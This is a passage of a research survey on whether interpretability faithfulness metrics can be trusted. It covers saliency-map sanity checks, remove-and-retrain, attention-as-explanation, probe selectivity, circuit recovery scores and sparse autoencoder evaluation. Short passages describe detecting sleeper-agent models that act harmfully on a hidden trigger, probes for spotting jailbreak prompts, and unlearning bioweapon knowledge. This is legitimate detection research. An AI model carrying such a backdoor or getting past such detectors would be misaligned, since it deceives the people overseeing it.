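Infidelity and monotonicity correlated with none of the other faithfulness metrics because neither separated the methods well enough to give a meaningful ranking. Monotonicity was a yes-or-no test of whether the model's output changes steadily in one direction. A little noise is enough to fail it, so most scores were 0. Infidelity measures how well the importance scores predict the effect of small changes to the input, and it gave nearly the same result for almost every method. Saifullah and colleagues consider both metrics unsuitable for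 this setting.

Monotonicity did well in Chan and colleagues' earlier test against random explanations, with a diagnosticity of 73 to 75 percent. But they calculated it as a correlation instead of a yes-or-no answer. The two studies reached opposite conclusions about "monotonicity" because they tested different procedures with the same name.

Occlusion ranked as the most faithful method for documents overall, perhaps partly because it replaces parts of the document with the same fillers that the deletion metrics use.

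### Written explanations

Language models can also explain their answers in ordinary sentences, and these explanations need different metrics. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) compared two metrics meant to measure how faithful such explanations are.

The simpler metric is an editing test. A researcher has the explanation minimally edited to support a different answer, then shows the edited version to the model in a new session and repeats the question. If the model switches to the new answer, the original explanation counts as faithful. The composite metric averages three scores. The first comes from a similar editing test, the second depends on whether the model can use the explanation to answer questions generated from it, and the third depends on whether the model detects that it lacks information when key words are removed from the question.

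Although the metrics overlap, they gave opposite results on 48.3 percent of the explanations for ECQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. The average across six data sets was 50.4 percent, about how often two coin tosses would differ.

However, part of the disagreement comes from how the researchers converted scores into yes-or-no labels. The editing test gives a yes or no, but the composite metric gives a number between 0 and 1, so Dhaini and colleagues set a cut-off meant to label the top quarter of scores as faithful. (Their counts imply that at least a third of the ECQA explanations passed, perhaps because many scores were tied.) If many more explanations pass one metric than another, the two metrics are bound to disagree about some of them, whatever they measure.

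On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the share of explanations rated faithful was about 44 percentage points higher under the composite metric than under the editing test. That difference accounts for 44 of the 52 points of disagreement, and another cut-off might remove much of it. On ECQA, the difference in shares accounts for only 19 of the 48 points. The other 29 points are disagreement about which explanations are faithful, not how many.

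Dhaini and colleagues also used each metric to select explained examples, which they put into prompts to help models answer new questions. For Mistral-7B on GSM8K, choosing the examples with the highest composite scores lowered accuracy by 5.7 percentage points compared with a random choice, while choosing them with the editing test lowered it by 40.5 points. The two metrics are therefore not interchangeable, but this result doesn't show which one measures faithfulness better, because a faithful explanation need not be a helpful example.

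### Scoring a circuit

Circuit researchers usually compare a model's behaviour on two prompts. The clean prompt might be "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". In the corrupted prompt Mary gives the drink, so the right answer is "John". The researcher measures the behaviour by subtracting the model's raw score for "John" from its raw score for "Mary". To test a circuit, the researcher runs the clean prompt again but replaces the activations outside the circuit with activations from the corrupted prompt. This is called patching. The share of the behaviour that the circuit recovers is

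$$R = \frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

where $m$ is the difference between the two raw scores. Suppose that it is 3.0 on the clean prompt, −1.0 on the corrupted prompt and 2.0 in the patched run. (These numbers are invented too.) Then $R$ is 3.0/4.0, or 0.75. A score of 0 means that the patched model does no better than on the corrupted prompt, and a score of 1 means that it matches the full model.

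$R$ can fall below 0 or rise above 1, even though it looks like a percentage. Some components may work against the correct answer, as a few attention heads do in GPT-2, a small language model that researchers have studied closely on this task. If a circuit leaves those components out, the patched model can favor "Mary" more strongly than the full model does. A patched value of 3.8 gives an $R$ of 1.2. If the circuit leaves out components that the others depend on, the patched value might drop to −1.4, giving an $R$ of −0.1.

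If the aim is to reproduce what the full model does, a score of 1.2 is worse than a score of 1 and as far off as 0.8. Even a score of exactly 1 can be an accident, when a circuit omits one component that helps and another that hinders and the two omissions cancel out.

The ratio also becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted values are close together. With a clean value of 0.5, a corrupted value of 0.4 and a patched value of 0.7, $R$ is 3.0, even though all three values are nearly the same. If a second prompt pair has values of 4.0, 0.0 and 3.0, in the same order, its $R$ is 0.75, and the average of the two ratios is about 1.9. Averaging the values across the two pairs first and then calculating a single ratio gives about 0.8, and a paper could report either result as "recovery".

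Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, examined how much circuit faithfulness scores depend on the type of ablation. Researchers can replace an activation with zero, its average over many prompts, or its value on a corrupted prompt. They can replace a component's whole output or only what it sends along particular connections, at every word or only at some. Miller and colleagues found that the scores are highly sensitive to such changes, including some that seem insignificant, and concluded that a score reflects the researcher's choices as well as the circuit.

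They also concluded that the ablation changes the task that the circuit has to perform. Activations from the corrupted prompt still carry the information that the sentence is about Mary and John and that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to choose the right name. If the researcher instead sets everything outside the circuit to zero, the circuit has to supply that information as well. Two correct scores could therefore differ because a circuit does well on the easier task and badly on the harder one.

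### Errors and different questions

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that the same is true of most disagreement about attributions. They first prove that three common metrics can each rank a different explanation of the same prediction highest. Their imaginary model has four input features and outputs 20 when all four are present. Removing only feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. The features also interact, so these numbers don't determine the output for a pair. Features 1 and 2 alone give an output of 1, features 2 and 3 give 7, features 3 and 4 give 6, and features 1 and 4 give 5.

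| Top two features in the explanation | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The explanation in the top row gives the features importances of 12, 3, 2 and 1. It predicts the effect of removing each feature exactly, so its infidelity is 0. But its top two features produce almost no output by themselves, so its sufficiency is the worst of the three. Comprehensiveness is best for features 3 and 4, because removing them cuts the output from 20 to 1. The model is fully known and every calculation is exact, so none of these differences comes from measurement error.

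Shanklin and colleagues trace such conflicts to three choices. The first is how to interpret the explanation, for example as meaning that the prediction depends on certain words, or that those words are enough to produce it. The second is which altered inputs to compare when testing that interpretation. The third is how to combine the results, for instance as an average or a correlation. They rewrote eight existing metrics in terms of these choices and showed that each rewritten version ranks explanations exactly as the original does.

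Shanklin and colleagues then distinguish three reasons why metrics might disagree. Researchers may have rival ideas of what faithfulness is, they may share one idea but fill in its details differently, or they may try to measure exactly the same quantity and do it imperfectly. Shanklin's group thinks its eight metrics differ mainly for the second reason. A list of three words doesn't state a claim, so whoever evaluates it has to supply one.

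This is convincing for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which plainly test different claims, but less convincing as a general account. The framework includes only metrics that judge an explanation by the model's outputs on the original and altered inputs, so all eight necessarily share that standard. It leaves out tests that retrain the model, and the analysis does not cover circuits. Monotonicity and infidelity also gave nearly every method the same score on documents, which is a flaw even if metrics test different claims.

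If two researchers agree on all three choices (the claim, the comparisons and the method of combining results) and their metrics still rank explanations differently, at least one of the metrics is wrong. In the film review example, both researchers wanted to know whether the classifier relied on what the words mean. The blanks and the likely words were two imperfect ways of removing that meaning, so the reversal was an error. But if the classifier will be used on documents with words blacked out, its reaction to blanks matters, and the blank token is the right comparison. Shanklin and colleagues accept that a disagreement caused by the choice of filler can be an error or can reflect a difference in what the researchers want to know.

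Their main example shows how far a practical setting can decide such questions. In the United States, a lender that rejects an application must tell the applicant the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons by comparing the applicant with the profile of an approved customer and dividing the difference in their scores among factors such as credit history and missed payments. Each factor's share is the average effect of changing it, taken over every order in which the factors could be changed. The notice names the factors with the largest shares.

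The bank's procedure leaves open which approved customer to use. The bank's researchers illustrated it with a strong profile, at the favourable 75th percentile on every measure, while Shanklin and colleagues argue for someone who only just qualified. The notice is supposed to show applicants where they fell short, and one of the two methods suggested in the official guidance uses people at or slightly above the passing score. This setting therefore fairly clearly favours someone who only just qualified, a choice the bank's procedure allows.

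The procedure gives no clear answer about factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but only in combination, while missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 equally, so each of the two interacting factors gets 2, and a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Yet fixing either interacting factor would lower the log-odds by 4, more than fixing either listed factor. If the lender's figure for credit use was wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

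Ranking each factor by the effect of fixing it alone also fails, but in a different case. If a penalty applies when *either* of two factors is bad, and both are, fixing one changes nothing, so this ranking would attribute none of the penalty to either factor. Shanklin and colleagues offer no rule that handles both cases, and they leave users of the bank's procedure to justify splitting the effect.

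## Which early explanation metrics were later discredited?

Disagreement between two metrics doesn't show which one is flawed, so researchers have to test the metrics themselves. In 2018 and 2019, they tested four common practices: judging saliency maps by eye, deleting parts of the input, reading attention weights as explanations, and treating a probe's accuracy as a measure of what a model has learned.

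The word "discredited" covers three different outcomes for these four practices. A test can refute a metric by showing that it doesn't measure the property it is meant to measure, limit it to a narrower claim than its users had made, or expose a fault that researchers then repair while keeping the basic idea.

### Judging saliency maps by eye

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, observed that visual appeal had often guided the development of saliency methods. Guided BackProp, for example, modifies the plain gradient map, which scores each pixel by how much a tiny change in it would change the output. Guided BackProp sets negative values to zero at certain steps on the way back through the network, which produces more attractive pictures. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that these pictures aren't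 clearly better explanations.

Adebayo and colleagues put such maps next to the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. The two looked strikingly similar, although an edge detector doesn't use the model at all. To find out which saliency methods do depend on the model, the team ran the following test:

1. Compute the saliency map for an image, such as a photograph of a bird, using the trained network.
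2. Replace the parameters of the network's top layer, the one nearest the output, with random values and compute the map again.
3. Measure how similar the two maps are, for example by correlating the order in which they rank the pixels.
4. Randomise the next layer down as well, and repeat until nothing that the network learned remains.

A map that explains a network's reasoning should change when the network is randomised, because a random network can't recognise birds. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed this test. Guided BackProp failed, as did Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and Guided BackProp maps together. The maps from both failed methods stayed almost the same even when the whole network was random.

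In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95 percent of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than guessing on new images, yet Guided BackProp still highlighted most of the digit.

Two other methods, integrated gradients and gradient × input, show why judging maps by eye is unreliable. The bird was still visible in their maps after several stages of randomisation, but once the researchers took account of whether each pixel counted for or against the prediction, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost immediately. The bird stays visible because both methods multiply a gradient by the pixel's own value. In an image of a white digit on a black background, the black pixels have a value of zero, so they score zero whatever the gradient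 is, and the digit's shape appears in the map of any network. Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that this multiplication carries the input's structure into the map, though they warn that conclusions about images don't transfer directly to text.

These results show that visual inspection is not a valid test of faithfulness. People can still use it to judge plausibility, which is whether a map looks convincing. The practice seems to have declined only slowly, judging by how many papers in Nauta and colleagues' review offered only examples.

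### Criticism of the randomisation test

A map can also stay the same after randomisation because the correct answer hasn't changed. A standard image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a good map might highlight it for both a trained network and a random one. Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, they combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and made the label depend only on the espresso. Guided BackProp highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for a random one, so it passed the test.

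Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle behind the test but doubt that it can separate good methods from bad ones, because plain gradients and Guided BackProp both pass on the new tasks. Their evidence is mostly example maps that readers have to judge by eye, but the design of each task at least determines what a correct map should show.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the test rewards noise. One of its similarity measures, called SSIM, compares two maps patch by patch and includes the factor

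$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance (how far they rise and fall together), and $C$ is a small constant. Suppose that both variances are 0.05, the covariance is 0.03 and $C$ is 0.0009. The factor is then about 0.60. A method that ignored the image and produced fresh random noise each time would have a covariance of about zero, which lowers the factor to about 0.01. Since low similarity counts as success, the noise gets a nearly perfect score. Gradient maps tend to be noisy, which helps them pass.

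Randomising from the top down also leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above can't either, so a faithful method should give the lake a low score before and after randomisation. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy information past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of such a network, its outputs still correlated with the original ones.

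Binder and colleagues set out to explain why Guided BackProp and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) do badly on the randomisation test but clearly beat plain gradients when researchers blur parts of the image and record the effect on the output. This comparison is weak evidence by itself, because several team members had helped to invent LRP and blurring tests have their own problems. The argument about noise is much stronger, since it follows from the formula. The team concluded that nobody should adopt or reject a method based solely on the randomisation test.

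In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two repairs. One, the "smooth" version, adds noise to the image 50 times and averages the maps before comparing them, so most of the random variation cancels out. Gradient methods then do worse, and the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrinks from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network.

The "efficient" version doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel. It randomises the whole network at once and measures whether the map becomes more complex:

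$$\frac{\xi(\hat{e}) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the map for the trained network, $\hat{e}$ is the map for the random one, and $\xi$ is entropy, which is high when a map's values are spread evenly over many levels. If the entropy rises from 2.0 for the trained network to 2.5 for the random one, the score is 0.25. Hedström and colleagues tested ten methods and found that none was consistently best. The entropy doesn't depend on where in the image the values are, so if the highlight moves from the bird to an equally large patch of sky, the score is still zero even though the map has changed completely. The repaired test therefore misses a change that the original would have detected.

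The original test remains in use. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomise networks from the top down and report rank correlations, much as Adebayo and colleagues did. Researchers have also built methods to pass the test. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modifies existing methods so that the possible labels compete for each pixel. The modified methods pass the test, but the paper says only that the change "possibly" improves the saliency maps.

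### Deleting pixels and retraining

One objection to deletion metrics is that the damaged images are unlike anything in the training data. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this matters.

Researchers took a network that classified 76.68 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly and replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels in each photograph with an average colour. Accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. A new network trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53 percent. The lost information therefore accounts for only about 13 percentage points of the original drop, and the other 63 come from testing the first network on a kind of image it was never trained on.

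Their solution was a benchmark called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". For every image in the training and test sets, it uses the explanation method to rank the pixels by importance and replaces the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent. It then trains a new network from scratch on the altered images and measures how far accuracy falls, with a larger fall indicating a better explanation.

Hooker and colleagues first tried this on artificial data with 16 features, only 4 of which carried information about the label. They used the worst possible ranking, with the 12 useless features at the top. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as they removed features, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until they started removing the informative features.

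On photographs, the popular methods of plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided BackProp did no better than a random ranking of the pixels, and usually worse. They didn't beat an edge detector either. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Both compute maps for 15 noisy copies of an image, then SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squares of the maps' values, while VarGrad takes the variance of the values.

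The benchmark takes a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues made 540 altered data sets, some of them for a variant that keeps the important pixels instead of removing them, and trained five networks on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) compared eight methods at five levels of deletion, three times each. Because this required 120 runs per data set, the researchers left out ImageNet and used a collection of much smaller images.

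A more basic problem is that the retrained network isn't the one the explanation is about. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very probably informative to the original network too. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, proved that this reasoning can fail. In a simplified version of their example, each input is two coin tosses, and the label is the result of the first. One model uses the first toss, and a badly trained one uses the second.

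A faithful explanation of the bad model highlights the second coin. Removing that coin leaves the first, so a retrained network is always right and the explanation gets the worst possible score. Removing the first coin reduces the retrained network to chance accuracy, so a rule that always highlights that coin, regardless of the model, gets the best possible score for both models. ROAR therefore measures which features carry information about the label, whether or not the model uses them.

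Song and colleagues also found that the benchmark favours certain shapes. On photographs of birds, they removed either scattered random pixels or a single random rectangle of the same total area:

| Share of image removed | Accuracy, random pixels | Accuracy, random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.6% | 65.9% |
| 50% | 71.0% | 28.2% |
| 90% | 62.0% | 5.3% |

Deleting a rectangle of pixels uses no more information about the model than deleting scattered pixels, since neither uses any. The rectangle still looks like a much better explanation, because a network can fill in scattered gaps from the neighbouring pixels but can't fill in a missing head.

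Blurring a saliency map makes its highlighted areas more compact. It improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, and in 78 of 81 on ROAD, a later benchmark designed to fix some of ROAR's problems. A blurred map might really rank the pixels better, even though, as Song and colleagues stress, blurring can't add information about the model. Smoothing a grainy photograph doesn't add information either, but it can make the subject easier to see. The rectangles are therefore more convincing evidence of bias. The same bias may explain part of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which, as Hooker and colleagues noticed, tend to remove whole objects.

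ROAR fixed one fault in deletion metrics but introduced another. Researchers still use it, and Song and colleagues list users from 2019 to 2025. Deletion without retraining is also still common. Manna and Sett (2024), in *Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes*, include several versions of it among the usual measures of faithfulness, although they suspect that some are severely misleading.

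### Reading attention weights as explanations

Attention weights are convenient because the model computes them anyway. In the language models of the mid-2010s, a recurrent network processed the text word by word and produced a set of numbers for each position. The attention mechanism took a weighted average of these sets, and researchers treated the weight at each position as the importance of the word there.

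In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) challenged the use of attention weights as explanations. They used eight classification data sets and two question-answering tasks, according to *Attention is not not Explanation* (Wiegreffe and Pinter, 2019). Jain and Wallace first compared attention weights with two other measures of importance, gradients and the effect of leaving a word out. These two measures agreed well with each other but not with attention. They then looked for alternative weights that would leave the prediction almost unchanged, first by shuffling the real weights and then by searching for the most different ones. Such weights were easy to find, and Jain and Wallace concluded that the original weights couldn't be a faithful explanation.

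Very different attention weights can produce nearly the same prediction. Suppose a network gives three positions in a film review scores of 2.0, 1.9 and 2.1 for positive sentiment. With weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, the average is 2.00. Reversing the weights gives 2.07. Scores at different positions can be this similar because a recurrent network can mix or move information between words before the attention mechanism weighs it, as *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) explains. A high weight on "film" may therefore be a weight on information that came from "superb".

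Wiegreffe and Pinter found the comparison with other importance measures convincing, but not the search for alternative weights. A trained part of the model computes the real weights, whereas Jain and Wallace searched for theirs separately for each text, without showing that any trained model would produce them. The search also had few constraints. An average film review in one of the data sets has 179 tokens (words or punctuation marks), so the search could adjust 179 weights and had to preserve only one output. Wiegreffe and Pinter add that attention might provide an explanation without being the only possible one.

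Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The simplest gives every word the same attention weight and checks whether the model gets worse. On two sets of news articles, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They excluded both datasets from their later tests, because attention can't explain much about a model that doesn't need it. Another test trains the same model from eight random starting points to measure how much attention weights vary with the starting point alone. On one type of hospital record they varied a lot, which makes the very different weights that Jain and Wallace found there less impressive.

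For the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a complete "adversarial" model to make the same predictions as the original with attention weights as different as possible. They succeeded, but the weights were less extreme than those set by hand. The last test gives the weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately, to see whether they improve its predictions. The table gives this model's F1 scores.

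| Source of the weights | Diabetes records | Anemia records | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weight for every word | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simpler model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original attention model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

On three of the four data sets, the original weights helped most and the adversarial weights did much worse. On the anemia records, the adversarial weights did just as well, so the test doesn't distinguish between the two explanations there. More importantly, the test shows only that the weights identify words useful for the task, not that the original model's prediction depended on those words. Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that Jain and Wallace's second experiment doesn't settle whether attention is faithful, but they didn't show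 that it is.

Other researchers tried to make attention a better explanation. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists several proposals, including training models to attend to fewer words and accounting for the size of the numbers that each weight multiplies. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes an experiment in which Serrano and Smith removed words until the prediction changed, and found that attention multiplied by its gradient identified the important words better than attention alone. Bastings and Filippova asked why anyone needed attention for this purpose when saliency methods already existed, though those methods also had problems.

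Researchers still use attention weights as explanations, although the debate limited what they can claim from them. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a system that predicts which laws apply to a legal case and uses attention scores to show which sentences mattered. The paper cites both sides of the dispute and adopts Wiegreffe and Pinter's point that an explanation need not be the only possible one. To check the scores, the researchers removed the sentences with the highest attention and recorded how the predictions changed, a deletion test without the retraining that Hooker and colleagues recommended.

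Wiegreffe and Pinter's experiments covered only recurrent networks with a single layer of attention. Modern language models have many layers, each with many attention heads, so neither side's results necessarily apply to them.

### Probe accuracy

Between about 2016 and 2019, researchers trained probes on language models to find out what the models had learned about language, and took high accuracy as evidence that a layer encoded a property such as parts of speech. But a probe with enough parameters can memorise which label belongs to which word, whatever the model has learned about grammar.

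Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to detect this, which Barez and colleagues recommend in their survey. In a control task, each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs, so "cat" might always be class 7 and "run" always class 2. The language model can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have memorised them. The probe's selectivity is the difference between its two accuracies:

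$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

Here are three invented probes for parts of speech:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 92% | 60% | 32 points |
| Large | 94% | 88% | 6 points |
| Very small | 70% | 20% | 50 points |

The large probe is the most accurate, but it does nearly as well on random labels, so its 94 percent accuracy could come mostly from memorising words. The small probe is almost as accurate and much worse at memorising, so its accuracy is better evidence that the layer encodes parts of speech. The very small probe has the highest selectivity even though it gets three words in ten wrong, so researchers need to report accuracy as well as selectivity.

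Selectivity also doesn't show whether the model *uses* the information. Two further methods soon followed. Voita and Titov (2020) measured how easily a probe can extract a property, by taking the probe's complexity into account as well as its accuracy. Elazar and colleagues (2021) introduced amnesic probing, which removes the information and checks whether the model gets worse. If the probe reads a property along a direction $w$, the method subtracts the part of the activation $h$ that lies in that direction:

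$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

For example, if $h$ is (3, 4) and $w$ is (1, 0), subtracting the component of $h$ along $w$ leaves (0, 4). If the model then does worse at its task, it was probably using the information in that component, unless the subtraction also damaged something else. If the model does just as well, there may be a second copy of the information elsewhere in the network. Barez and colleagues warn about both problems.

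Another check is to probe a network that has not been trained. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 demonstration in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social perception in a dead fish. The paper reports a similar test on a copy of the language model BERT with random parameters. When the model was given 300 sentences from film reviews, a simple probe could still predict the reviews' sentiment with some success. Even a random network turns different words into different activations, so a probe can learn to tell "awful" from "superb". A probe's accuracy therefore doesn't by itself show that training taught the model anything.

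The paper recommends repeating every analysis on a randomised copy of the network. It reports that, for probes, this eliminates some false discoveries and makes many of the remaining effects much smaller. Sparse autoencoders can also find plausible-looking features in random networks. Adebayo and colleagues did something similar to the proposed check with saliency maps in 2018.

Probes are still among the most widely used tools for studying neural networks, according to Barez and colleagues. They advise researchers to report control tasks, use the simplest probe that works and repeat the analysis with different random seeds. They treat an accurate probe as evidence only that information is present.

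For some purposes, a linear detector is useful whether or not the model relies on the direction the detector measures. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) built a simple one for "sleeper agents", which are models trained to behave normally until a trigger, such as a particular year in the prompt, sets off harmful behaviour. Given a random triggered input and a random untriggered one, the detector scores the triggered input higher more than 99 percent of the time.

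### Why the list keeps growing

Manna and Sett remark that measures of faithfulness evolve by fixing faults found in earlier ones. In these four cases, the old measures mostly survived alongside their replacements, although "evolve" suggests that they die out. The four disputes together produced more than a dozen new tests, including two kinds of randomisation test and two repairs, ROAR and two variants of it, Wiegreffe and Pinter's four tests of attention, and three ways of checking a probe.

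The old metrics survive partly because they require less computation. Deleting pixels takes a few extra runs of an existing model, while ROAR requires training new networks for every method and every level of deletion. The replacements also don't measure quite the same thing. Passing the randomisation test shows that a map depends on the model, but the map can still be wrong about it. ROAR deals with unfamiliar images by evaluating a different network from the one being explained. A researcher who switches to the new test therefore loses something the old one provided, and can cite published criticism of either.

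The evidence that the older practices survive comes mostly from individual papers. It includes counts from before and after the criticism only for anecdotal evaluation, from Nauta and colleagues, so deletion scores, attention weights and unchecked probes may have become rarer without disappearing.

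## Which mechanistic interpretability metrics were later discredited?

Since about 2023, mechanistic interpretability researchers have examined their own metrics with the kind of test that Adebayo and colleagues devised for saliency maps. Most of the criticism concerns three practices: judging a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by how well it reconstructs activations, judging a written description of a feature by how well a language model can use it, and locating information by patching activations. One of these scores failed outright at a task people had used it for, and the others measure something narrower than many researchers had assumed, though none turned out to be worthless.

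### Sparsity and loss recovered

An SAE's two goals, an accurate copy of the activations and few active features, conflict, because a copy made from more features is more accurate but harder to read. Researchers measure sparsity by L0, the average number of features active on each token. To measure the quality of the copy, they run the language model with the SAE's output in place of the real activations and record its loss, which is high when the model gives the correct next token a low probability. "Loss recovered" converts this into a score:

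$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{reconstructed}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}{L_{\text{original}} - L_{\text{ablated}}}$$

$L_{\text{ablated}}$ is the loss after researchers remove the layer's activations, often by replacing them with zeros. A score of 1 means the model predicts text as well with the copy as with the original activations, and 0 means it predicts no better with the copy than with the activations removed.

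If the loss is 3.0 with the original activations and 3.2 with the SAE's copy, the score depends on how much wiping out the layer raises the loss. If the loss rises to 12, the score is −8.8/−9.0, or 0.98. If it rises only to 4, the score is −0.8/−1.0, or 0.80, even though the SAE does the same damage. A loss of 12 is worse than guessing, since a model that gave equal probability to 50,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8. The 0.98 therefore looks impressive mainly because the SAE is being compared with a broken model.

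One fix is to leave out the ablated loss. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which presents a large collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses the plain increase in loss as its main measure of reconstruction. The increase would be 0.2 in both cases. The paper also warns that researchers have not agreed on any reliable metric for SAE quality.

The plain increase in loss still doesn't measure whether the features mean anything. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives the extreme case of an infinitely large dictionary with a separate feature for every possible activation. Only one feature would be active at a time and the copy would be perfect, so the loss wouldn't increase, but researchers would learn nothing from the dictionary about how the activations are organised.

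In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how many true features a finite SAE, like those used in practice, can miss while still reconstructing activations well. They created artificial activations with 100 dimensions, building each from a pool of 3,200 known features with about 20 active at a time, and gave four types of SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types reproduced about 71 percent of the variance in the activations. But three of them found only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, nearly all among the most common, while the fourth, TopK, found 43 percent.

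When every feature was equally common, TopK found 99.9 percent of them, so the task was possible. Another type, BatchTopK, reproduced about 67 percent of the variance in that setting and matched 3 features out of 3,200. The artificial features occur independently of one another, unlike real ones, so these percentages can't be applied to language models. They do show that an SAE can get a respectable reconstruction score while missing almost all the features it was supposed to find.

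### Better reconstruction, similar usefulness

Researchers can't count the true features of a real language model, but they can check whether an SAE helps with a task whose correct answers are known. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as recognising front-page headlines or ungrammatical sentences. They trained ordinary probes on a model's activations, and other probes on a small number of SAE features. For each task they used validation data to choose the best method, once with the SAE probes among the candidates and once without, and compared the two choices on new test data.

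With plentiful, balanced data, adding the SAE probes slightly lowered the average result. They didn't help when data was scarce or imbalanced either, and an ordinary probe also did better in a direct comparison on mislabelled data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, which is the probability that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one. The AUC fell to 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French, because the feature responded to the English words more than to the idea.

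Kantamneni and colleagues then compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the team notes that newer designs reconstruct activations better at the same sparsity. Probes using the newer designs were only slightly better, and the trend wasn't statistically significant. Progress on the field's main metric had made little measurable difference to probing.

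Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in March 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful requests and tested them on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that weren't in the training data. They also included harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to put a dangerous question into capital letters. They expected SAE probes to do well because a probe built on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

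The ordinary linear probe scored above 0.999 on the new jailbreaks. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data well. Probes with about 20 features could, but they did worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the SAE's copy of the activations also scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on them, so the copy was missing information that mattered for the task.

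SAEs did help Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their training data. A feature that seemed to represent question marks separated harmful from harmless prompts suspiciously well, and they discovered that only the harmless training set contained questions. They cleaned up the data, which probably helped the linear probe too. They also became less sure that even a perfect SAE should outperform the linear probe, since "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts.

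The third negative result is about unlearning, or removing dangerous knowledge from a model. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, looked for features that often fire on texts related to bioweapons and rarely on ordinary texts. Whenever one of these features fired, they set it to a large negative value. Setting it to zero instead had no noticeable effect. They tested the model on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, using only questions it had originally answered correctly in all 24 orderings of the four options.

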